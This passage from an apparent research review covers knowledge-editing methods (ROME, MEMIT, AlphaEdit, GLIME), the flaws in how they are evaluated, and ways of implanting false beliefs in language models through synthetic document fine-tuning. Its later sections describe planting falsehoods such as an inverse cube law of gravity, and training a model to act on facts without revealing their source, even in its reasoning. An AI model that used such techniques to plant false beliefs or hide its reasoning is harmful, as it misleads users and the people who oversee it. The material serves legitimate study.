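h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

For this to change the output as intended, v must take different values in the two runs, and later computation must respond to it. Two unrelated directions at right angles can supply these properties:

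v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected direction, like the second unit in the earlier example, varies but cannot affect the output, while the dormant direction, like the third unit, can affect the output but stays constant. A probe could read the property perfectly from the disconnected direction, but an edit along that direction alone would not change the output. If the runs differ by D along the disconnected direction, patching along v adds D/2 along each direction. The dormant part of the patch changes the output, so v appears to be where the model stores the property.

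Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. These layers compute a long vector and multiply it by a matrix that shortens it, which discards many directions. In a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, gradient descent found a direction that appeared to encode the names' positions. This direction was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task.

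Researchers dispute whether this should be called an illusion. Imagine three hidden units with the values x, −x and x, which the network adds together to output x. Copying only the first unit from run A into run B gives x_A − x_B + x_B = x_A, the output of run A. By the definition above, the first unit's direction is illusory, because it is the sum of a disconnected part, (1, −1, 0)/√2, and a dormant part, (1, 1, 0)/√2, divided by √2. But the unit holds x and feeds the output, so it seems reasonable to say that it represents x. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected along these lines that even intuitive explanations can count as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

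Makelov and colleagues accept that a layer could contain two signals that cancel out, but think it implausible that this happens in every MLP layer where their argument predicts such a direction. They don't reject the method as a whole, and in the same name task they found a direction in the hidden states passed between layers that did encode position. They confirmed this by examining both the final output and the components that used the direction. For an engineer who only wants a different output, the dispute matters less than whether other readouts change too. It matters more to anyone who uses a successful edit to infer where a model stores a fact, because Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change in the weights, the kind ROME makes.

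## Knowledge edits judged by the answer they were trained to give

A knowledge edit is trained to raise the probability of one short answer after one prompt. Papers on editing methods often report success rates close to 100%, but they usually measure success by almost the same probability. The rates fall, often by a lot, when the edited model has to write the answer by itself.

### How ROME writes a fact

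ROME is a locate-and-edit method. Such methods find where in the model a hidden state most influences a factual answer, usually at the last token of the subject's name, and then change the weights there. A common test case is the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The prompt p is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and the edit replaces the old object o, "French", with the new object o*, "English".

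ROME edits a matrix W in an MLP layer, and the key k* is again the matrix's input at the end of the subject's name. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give the objective for the new value in the form used by MEMIT, an extension of ROME that can write many facts at once:

v* = argmin_v { −(1/N) Σ_j log P_v(o* | x_j + p) + D_KL(P_v(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′)) }

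P_v is the model's probability distribution when v replaces the output of W at the end of the name. The x_j are short texts placed before the prompt so that v* doesn't depend on the prompt coming first. D_KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The D_KL term keeps the model's predictions after p′, "Danielle Darrieux is a", close to what they were.

The method then writes v* into the weights by choosing the change Δ that minimises

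|(W + Δ)k* − v*|² + λ Σ_i |Δk_i|²

The k_i are keys for facts that should stay the same. With C = Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ, the solution is

Δ = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ (k*k*ᵀ + λC)⁻¹

This is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one. As λ shrinks towards zero, (W + Δ)k* approaches v*, the output ROME requires. After the edit, W outputs roughly v* whenever the model processes the actress's name.

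Only the first term of the objective for v* concerns the new fact, and that term rewards only the tokens of "English". It doesn't cover what the model writes after that word or how it uses the fact in other kinds of sentence.

### The usual scores

Researchers usually report three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits for which P(o* | p) > P(o | p), meaning that "English" is now more likely than "French". Generalisation is the same comparison on a paraphrase, such as "Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of". Specificity, or locality, measures the effect on unrelated facts. For example, after a prompt about another native speaker of French, "French" should still be more likely than "English".

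The efficacy comparison is easy to pass. If the model gives "English" a probability of 2% and "French" 1%, the edit counts as a success even though the model would nearly always write something else.

Some datasets, such as the question set ZsRE, don't include an old answer for comparison. For these, researchers count how many tokens of the new answer the model ranks first when it is given the correct earlier tokens at each step, a method called teacher forcing. Teacher forcing makes no difference to a one-token answer such as "English", but it can hide errors in longer ones.

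Suppose the hospital's engineers edit a model to hold that Velorin, their made-up drug, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The edit fails, and the model still answers "University of Basel". Treating each word as one token, teacher forcing gives this result:

| Tokens supplied after the question | Model's first choice | Correct token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | University | Massachusetts | No |
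| Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | Yes |
| Massachusetts Institute | of | of | Yes |
| Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | Yes |

The failed edit scores 75% because the test shows the model the word "Massachusetts", and the model can guess the rest from it. In free generation, the model continues from its own first word and gives the old answer.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how much credit models get in this way. They gave 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B, and a second model, used as a judge, rated only 33% of its answers as agreeing with the dataset's. Under teacher forcing, the model was credited with 40.6% of the answer tokens on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. A locality score that differs so little between the two groups is unlikely to reveal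 that an edit has damaged the model's recall of unrelated facts.

Requiring every token to match doesn't solve the problem, because under that rule the unedited model scored 0.5% even on questions it could answer. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without a reference answer. This suits tests of locality, where nothing should change, but it can't show whether the model has learned the new fact.

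### From 96% to 39%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much such scoring overstates the success of the edits. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

They compared six methods: ROME; MEMIT; FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer; MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change; and GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memory. Across three models, the average success rate on QAEdit was 95.6% under the usual evaluation, but 38.9% when the models wrote their own answers and another model judged them. The rate also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions in QAEdit can't be the main reason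 for the drop.

The average combines very different scores from different methods. GRACE and WISE scored between 1% and 22% on QAEdit in the realistic test, while the other four methods averaged about 56%.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one part of the evaluation at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

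| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: bare question, teacher forcing, token matches | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Let the model generate freely | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Have a model judge the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
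| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Teacher forcing explains only part of the drop. For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came in the last row. In the earlier rows, the evaluation cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything the model wrote after that. Without task instructions, the change in the last row alone lowered FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%.

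One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Such outputs are to be expected when the training objective covers only the tokens of the answer.

Only the second of these replies is factually wrong. The repeated name is a bad reply, but the model did produce the new fact without help, so the edit partly carried over to free text. The fourth row is probably the better estimate of how often a model can produce the new answer, and the last row of how often it gives a usable reply. By the fourth row's measure, ROME succeeds on nearly four questions in five. GRACE's edits, by contrast, mostly failed once the prompt contained anything besides the original question.

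### After a thousand edits

Anyone maintaining a real model would need to make many edits to the same copy. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time and found that the success rate in free generation averaged 9.3% across editing methods, or about 3% excluding FT-M. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but its score on unrelated questions fell to 20% or less in every model.

Most of these edits also failed on the readout they were trained on, so their failures aren't artifacts of a single readout. ROME scored only 3% to 11% with teacher forcing and 0.1% in free generation, which suggests that the accumulated edits had broken the model. WISE in Llama 2 is closer to a readout-specific artifact, because it scored 80.2% with teacher forcing but 19.5% in free generation.

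Park and colleagues also made 1,000 edits, and counted an edit as successful only if the next 50 tokens the model freely generated included the new object and left out the old one. MEND scored only 0–1%, as did IKE, which supplies the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. MEMIT reached 90.9% on CounterFact in Llama 3 8B, although it had scored zero in the same model in Yang and colleagues' test. Much of this difference is probably due to how the edits were applied, because Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT works best when it writes all the facts in one batch. The two tests also used different questions, and MEMIT scored only 48.7% on ZsRE in Park and colleagues' experiments.

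The strict test catches cases where a model returns to its old answer that a probability comparison would miss. One edited model wrote that Melilla, a Spanish city on the North African coast, is part of Europe, and then placed it in "the northernmost part of Africa". The test can also be too harsh. Another model gave an actor's mother tongue as Dutch, as the edit required, and added that he has a good understanding of French. The test counted this as a failure because French was the old answer, although both statements can be true.

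### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

All of these tests count the new answer as correct, and none checks whether the model also gives it when it shouldn't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added prompts such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". After an edit that changes her mother tongue to English, a model that had learned the new fact should no longer complete this prompt with "English". They also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false.

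They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 with each of nine locate-and-edit methods. The table gives the results for MEMIT, which are fairly typical. MCF is a version of CounterFact, and WCF is a similar dataset based on Wikipedia data. They counted only exact matches in the first two columns of figures.

| Model and dataset | New answer to the normal prompt | New answer to the negated prompt | New fact judged true |
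|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MCF | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, WCF | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MCF | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WCF | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |

How these methods work helps explain the negation result. "Darrieux" comes before "is not", so the edited matrix outputs the same v* in both sentences, and only later computation can account for the negation. Later layers could use v* correctly if it carried something like "native language: English". But the objective equally rewards a v* that mainly promotes the word "English", and that value will promote it after "not" as well.

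Liu and colleagues also trained edits on the negated sentence, "is not English", and then gave the model the normal prompt. With MEMIT on MCF in Llama, the model answered "English" 81.5% of the time. Gradient descent had again optimized a value to make "English" likely, and the method had stored it under much the same key.

They conclude that editing relies on shortcuts, much as adversarial attacks do. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the table, because they give no results for unedited models on the negated prompts. "English" sensibly completes a sentence about what a French actress's mother tongue is not, so an unedited model might often choose it too. The WCF dataset is also a clear exception. With each of the nine methods, the edited Llama gave the new answer to at most 8.2% of negated prompts there, compared with 65% to 78% of normal ones.

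The true-or-false results are better evidence of partial transfer than they look. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model labelled true both before and after the edit, so an edit with no effect would score 0%, not the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 64.6% is therefore a substantial change on a question whose answer doesn't contain the word "English". But a damaged model that labelled everything true would score 100%. Something like this may have happened with EMMET, another of the nine methods, in Qwen on MQuAKE, where the model labelled 74.1% of the new facts true but gave the new answer to only 38.2% of normal prompts. Including false statements would rule this out.

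### When the model writes one answer and picks another

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used multiple-choice questions as the held-out test. They edited 1,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3 8B and asked the model to choose between its original answer and the new one, in some versions with an "uncertain" option. They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from the list.

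| Model | New answer with teacher forcing | New answer in free generation | New answer chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

The unedited model's 45.7% also suggests how much teacher forcing inflates scores. RLEdit and UltraEdit clearly changed the model's written answers but hardly changed its multiple-choice answers. Gu and colleagues say that both methods scored below the unedited model on multiple choice, but their table puts both slightly above it.

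The probabilities of the old and new answers poorly predicted which one the model chose. After RLEdit, the log-likelihood of the new answer exceeded that of the old one by 8.17 on average, or odds of about 3,500 to 1, but the model chose the new answer less than half the time.

AlphaEdit is a variant of locate-and-edit that restricts the weight change to directions that should leave other facts unchanged. Its edits carried over almost completely from free text to multiple choice, so editing weights doesn't always cause surface compliance. However, the model's scores on general benchmarks fell steadily as the number of edits grew.

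Gu and colleagues treat the model's choice from the list as the test of whether its memory has really changed. That is hard to justify, because letter choices can be distorted as easily as written answers, as the steering-vector experiments showed. Gu and colleagues did check the effect of reordering the options, but their results for RLEdit and UltraEdit support only the narrower claim that these edits changed the model's written answers and largely failed to change its choices from the list. A failure on either measure could matter to the hospital, depending on whether its staff ask the model open questions or have it choose from a list.

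### Facts tied to the text around them

Some newer methods edit in a whole passage, such as a leaflet about Velorin, instead of a single fact. They usually train on the passage with the teacher-forced loss given earlier for steering vectors. When the model learns the leaflet's eighth sentence, it always has the first seven in its context, but a nurse who asks about the eighth fact won't include those sentences in the question.

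Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested edited models on three sets of passages in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. After editing with FT-M, Qwen2.5 7B reproduced the passages with at least 99.9% overlap, but when asked about individual facts, its answers contained the complete key phrase only 16% to 39% of the time. One passage said a man was 25 when he was elected to the local council, and another edited model gave his age as 35.

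Recall was worse for facts later in the passage. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) attributes this to context reliance, meaning that the model can recall a fact only when given the text that preceded it during editing. When the researchers put that text before the question, the model could recall the fact again.

Some of this recovery may be guesswork, because the surrounding text contains clues. Wu and colleagues found that even before any editing, the model's loss was lower on later sentences, although the facts in them were just as new to it. The pattern remained when they shuffled the sentences. They propose that the preceding text makes later facts easy to predict, so training stops reinforcing them before the model can recall them without that text.

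Unhelpful text before the prompt can also interfere with an edit. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and the prompt follows a sentence about FIBA, basketball's governing body. Sentences like this, which mention something linked to the old answer, reduced MEMIT's success rate in Llama from 90.9% to 72.7%. Sentences that named the old answer itself reduced it to 46.4%. Random sentences had a smaller effect.

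### Editors scored on free generation

Developers of editing methods have responded by changing their objectives and their tests. Park and colleagues changed the text that MEMIT places before the prompt during editing, using sentences that mention the subject, the old answer or the new one. When the prompt followed sentences linked to the old answer, this raised the edit's success rate from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding a penalty that keeps hidden states similar whatever text comes first raised it to 83.1%. Wu and colleagues randomly shift the position information of the preceding text during editing, so that the model can't rely on that text as much. In all 30 combinations of method, model and dataset, the model's answers about single facts overlapped more with the correct ones, by 4.4 points on average, but most of the gap between reciting a passage and answering questions about it remained.

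The largest improvement comes from GLIME, which Jung, Son and Lim (2026) introduce in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_edit + L_pref + λL_replay

The first part is the usual −log P(new answer | prompt), and the replay part repeats some earlier edits so the model keeps them. The preference part trains the model to favour the better of two replies to ordinary requests unrelated to the edits. GLIME also removes the component of each weight update that lies along directions important to earlier edits.

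Jung and colleagues applied 1,000 edits from MQuAKE, or 743 from ZsRE, one after another, then scored each method both with teacher forcing and in free generation. AlphaEdit was the strongest of the six older methods they compared.

| Model and dataset | AlphaEdit, teacher forcing | AlphaEdit, free generation | GLIME, teacher forcing | GLIME, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MQuAKE | 91.2% | 60.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% |
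| Llama 3.1 8B, ZsRE | 88.2% | 53.8% | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MQuAKE | 98.6% | 20.1% | 95.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 98.4% | 35.4% | 94.8% | 41.7% |

With teacher forcing, GLIME and AlphaEdit score almost equally well, and AlphaEdit is ahead in Qwen. Free generation reverses that ranking, with GLIME 57 points ahead on MQuAKE. GLIME's scores still drop by 11 to 53 points from teacher forcing to free generation, so its success also depends heavily on the model and the kind of question.

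On multiple-choice questions about the edited facts, Llama chose the new answer 63.3% of the time with GLIME and 43.4% with AlphaEdit. When Jung and colleagues removed the preference part of the loss, free generation hardly changed (82.6%), but the multiple-choice score fell to 1.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The score on unrelated facts also fell by about half, from 37.9% to 18.7%, so the model had probably lost much of its ability to handle multiple-choice questions. If so, the preference training helped mainly by protecting the general abilities the model needs to use an edited fact in a new format.

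After editing, Llama with GLIME could state 83% of the new facts but answered only 18.4% of the questions that required combining an edited fact with others.

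## Knowledge edits judged by what else the model should believe

If the hospital's model had fully learned that Velorin is unsafe in pregnancy, it would not only complete that one sentence correctly but also leave the drug out of a pregnant patient's medication plan, ask some patients whether they might be pregnant, and flag a leaflet recommending Velorin for morning sickness as unsafe. The objective of a knowledge edit covers none of these other behaviours, so they can serve as held-out readouts.

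### How far one fact reaches

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a triple (e, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit δ replaces (e, r, o) with (e, r, o*). Its ripple effect R(δ) is the set of other triples that the model must then add, change or delete. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change many other facts, including the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in Rome, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling would change few.

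Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits and tests facts up to two steps away from each one. If the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, the six kinds of test are:

- Logical generalisation: Prince is now a sibling of Carminowe.
- Facts about the new object: Carminowe's profession is now among the professions of Prince's siblings.
- Facts that lead to the subject: Carminowe is now a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
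- Aliases: Carminowe is also a sibling of Prince under his full name.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Other relations: Prince's mother stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the weights, though it still left many consequences wrong.

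### A two-step question

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, test consequences with questions that combine several facts. Suppose an edit changes the United Kingdom's head of government from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, and a user asks, "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The model needs two facts:

1. The British Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak, which is the edited fact.
2. Rishi Sunak's wife is Akshata Murty, which the edit leaves alone.

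A model that still relies on the old first fact will answer "Carrie Johnson".

ROME may fail here because its key comes from the last token of "United Kingdom", but the question contains "British" instead. Even if the key matches, a value that makes the model output "Rishi Sunak" won't necessarily help later layers retrieve his wife's name. Editing the second fact would be difficult for a different reason: the question never mentions Sunak, so the model has no token at which to compute his key in the usual way.

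*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that an edit is more likely to carry over to a related fact when the two facts have a high GradSim, a score for how similar their gradients are. If the gradients point in similar directions, a weight change that teaches the model one fact will tend to teach it the other.

The table gives Zhong and colleagues' results for two models. Each question combines two to four facts, and an edit may change one or more of them. A model gets credit if it correctly answers any of three wordings of a question.

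| Model | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Combined question answered | Combined question, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, unedited | – | 62.4% | 30.2% | 36.1% |
| Vicuna 7B, ROME | 99.7% | 92.1% | 6.9% | 12.1% |

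Zhong and colleagues kept only the chains in which the unedited GPT-J could recall every fact, yet it combined those facts correctly only 40.5% of the time. That figure is a fairer standard for the edited model than 100%, and the edited model still falls far short of it.

Having the model write out its reasoning more than doubled ROME's score in GPT-J but did not improve the unedited model's score. This fits the explanation above, since a model that writes "Rishi Sunak" as an intermediate answer has his name in the text when it takes the second step. Zhong and colleagues used the same idea in MeLLo, which keeps the edits in a separate memory. The model answers one sub-question at a time and checks each answer against the memory. MeLLo did much better than the methods that change weights.

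In both benchmarks, putting the new fact in the model's prompt worked better than editing its weights. But a model can give answers that agree with a statement in its prompt without treating it as fact, and neither benchmark tests for this.

### Measuring belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed their experiments to detect that difference. They used three groups of readouts to measure "belief depth", the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

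The first group tests whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. If the implanted fact is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven or describe safety rules for a commercial bakery. It might also have to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature.

The second group tests whether the model still treats the implanted fact as true when challenged. In one test, the system prompt tells the model that its recent training included something false and asks it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model has to find the error in a text that asserts the implanted fact. In a third, a second model argues against the fact over four turns.

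The third group uses truth probes on the hidden states. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. An implanted fact passes only if the probe classifies it as true and the fact it replaced as false. They also trained a stricter, adversarial probe on other implanted facts, labelled by whether they are really true. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects with no implanted fact. They then repeatedly trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe can therefore use any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and truths that holds across subjects.

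The other main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, usually implanted one at a time.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
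| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Slocum and colleagues wrote a description of several paragraphs for each fact, set in a world where the fact is true, and compared three ways of implanting it:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- AlphaEdit: they broke the description into single-sentence facts and wrote these into the weights.
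- Synthetic document fine-tuning: they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that all take the fact to be true, about 20 million tokens in total. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

### What each method changed

Slocum and colleagues show most of their rates as bars without printed values, so the table describes the pattern.

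| Readouts | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | High, but weaker for egregious facts | Low | High, but weaker for egregious facts |
| Resistance to challenge | Low | Low | High, except for some egregious facts |
| Standard truth probe | Fact usually passes, unless egregious | Poor | Fact usually passes, unless egregious |
| Adversarial truth probe | Detects the false facts | Detects the false facts | Misses all after-cutoff facts and 3 of the 5 before-cutoff facts |

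Their transcripts on the Kansas vote illustrate the second row. Voters rejected the amendment, with 59% against, but in the implanted story it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false training, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model answered that voters had defeated the amendment. The fine-tuned model repeated the false result and added that it had triggered a six-week abortion ban.

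Longer reasoning didn't undo the fine-tuning either. In Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had little effect on six implanted facts. The model switched between the true and false versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues note that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned, so this result might not hold for future models.

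The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer, which indicates how plausible the fact was beforehand, explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

AlphaEdit links one subject to one object, which suits "Danielle Darrieux" and "English" better than a story about a referendum. When Slocum and colleagues kept the sentences short, the model couldn't connect them into a coherent account, and when they added context, the edit also became attached to the surrounding words. The comparison therefore puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Its simpler edits carried over well to multiple choice in Gu and colleagues' test, but MQuAKE shows that even simple edits usually fail when a question combines them with other facts.

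### Why the documents worked

The most informative experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. More variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the fact in indirectly related contexts. An engineer who tested only direct questions would have missed this benefit.

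This makes sense if some shortcuts help a model predict only one kind of document. A model can learn to complete a paraphrase by memorising its phrasing, but that phrasing is less useful for predicting a recipe, a news story or an equipment manual. As the texts become more varied, the content they share becomes more useful for predicting them.

The false facts usually took hold after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious ones needed more. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether repeating documents could replace having more of them, using an egregious fact about an invented programming convention. With the same computing budget, belief in this fact on direct questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

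Increasing the number of rewrites per fact did not consistently improve AlphaEdit. The size of the weight change doesn't explain the difference between the methods either. Fine-tuning with rank-one changes to the weight matrices worked nearly as well as with the usual rank of 64 once the researchers trained for ten passes instead of one. ROME's change also has rank one, although it applies to a single matrix. What the change must make the model predict seems to matter more.

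The documents didn't have to look real. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference, while making the documents more consistent with the story and more direct about the fact strengthened the model's belief a lot. A notice at the top of each document saying that its content was false reduced belief only for egregious facts. But when Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats whose system prompt told it to pretend that the fact was true, it stopped asserting the fact once they removed the prompt. They think this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

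### One model, two laws of gravity

The fine-tuned models were not always consistent. One model, trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, used the false law F = Gm₁m₂/r³ to solve physics problems. But it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Both readouts are free text from the same model, so answer format doesn't explain why they disagree. The model probably kept what it had learned about the inverse square law and used it when asked to find errors, while a physics problem gave it no reason to compare the two laws. If so, there may be no single answer to which law the model "really" believes. The edit is good enough for someone who wants wrong solutions to physics problems, but inadequate for someone who needs the model to stay deceived while it checks its own work.

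Asking a model to find an error also implies that there is one, which might lead the model to reject something it otherwise treats as true. Asking the unedited model to find the false claim in a correct text would show how often this happens. This implication can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fine-tuned models usually failed to find the error when the implanted fact was more plausible.

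### From agreement to belief

Several readouts can easily suggest that a model believes a fact when it is only going along with its system prompt. The prompted model used the false fact in code, advice and estimates, and its hidden states passed the standard truth probe. From those results alone, Slocum and colleagues could have concluded that it believed the fact, but a model that was just going along with its prompt would produce the same results. The challenges could separate the two explanations, because a model that is going along with a prompt should stop when told to answer from its own knowledge.

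Slocum and colleagues tested pretending more directly by telling an unedited model to act as if the false fact were true. It did well on direct and multiple-choice questions but much worse when told to examine its reasoning. It also tended to drop the false fact when a wrong answer would cause real harm. The fine-tuned model kept to false facts far more often in that situation when they were subtle or set before its knowledge cutoff. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does something other than teach the model to play a role.

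Resistance to challenge is an imperfect test of belief, however, because models also abandon ordinary knowledge when shown evidence against it. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the fine-tuned models often abandoned the implanted fact. But for most classes of fact, a search that returned the false account moved the unedited model about as far toward that account. A fair test therefore has to compare implanted and genuine facts under the same challenge.

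The adversarial probe can mislead in both directions. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features related to whether something is normal. It may therefore have detected the documents' style rather than the model's disbelief. A nonlinear probe could also detect a fact that a linear probe misses, as the experiments on gender erasure showed.

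The measurements were also not entirely held out. Slocum and colleagues refined all three methods and reported the best version of each, although none of the measurements appeared in the training loss. They developed the fine-tuning procedure on Llama 3 70B, which also gave the strongest results. Some other models scored about 20 percentage points lower on two of the measures. The gap between the methods is probably too large for this selection to explain, but the reported level of success may be too high.

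*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have no crisp beliefs to check, only "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies". On that view, the three groups of readouts show which tendencies an edit has changed, and they don't need to establish that the model holds a belief. A researcher can require the tendencies that matter in a particular application.

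### Limits found since

In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research often found that a model could state the implanted fact when asked but still reasoned and acted the same way in an evaluation. They attribute this to salience, meaning that the model had learned the fact but nothing in the task brought it up.

Højmark and Scheurer got better results by leaving out the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages. Slocum and colleagues had used both to keep the fact out of unrelated conversations. Writing documents about the same kind of task as the evaluation also helped. Putting the evaluation's own prompts at the start of the training documents helped most, but it made some models worse as chat assistants, and Højmark and Scheurer largely stopped doing it. It also makes the evaluation a weaker held-out test, because the model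 has learned to associate those exact prompts with the fact.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar failure, in which synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behaviour in downstream tasks. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a downstream task. The results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues, because the synthetic documents were meant to change attitudes towards broad subjects, whereas Slocum and colleagues' tasks depended on one specific fact, such as an oven temperature. Together the results suggest that a model acts on a fact only when the task fairly clearly requires it.

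Implanted facts can also leave traces that ordinary knowledge does not. Slocum and colleagues compared a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning as it read web text unrelated to the facts, and the differences still revealed the subject of the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text to the training data reduces these traces but also affects how strongly the model accepts the false fact.

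Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the depth of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special tag. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions this rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On indirect implications and rough estimates, the model came close to models fine-tuned separately on each fact, except for events after the cutoff. It was clearly less resistant to challenge than those models, which supports Slocum and colleagues' decision to measure resistance separately.

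The separately fine-tuned models became worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones. Part of their apparent belief in an implanted fact may therefore come from a general loss of scepticism. The model trained on many tagged facts kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. The rate rose further, but the training had now targeted this measurement directly. They warn that the model could have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before.

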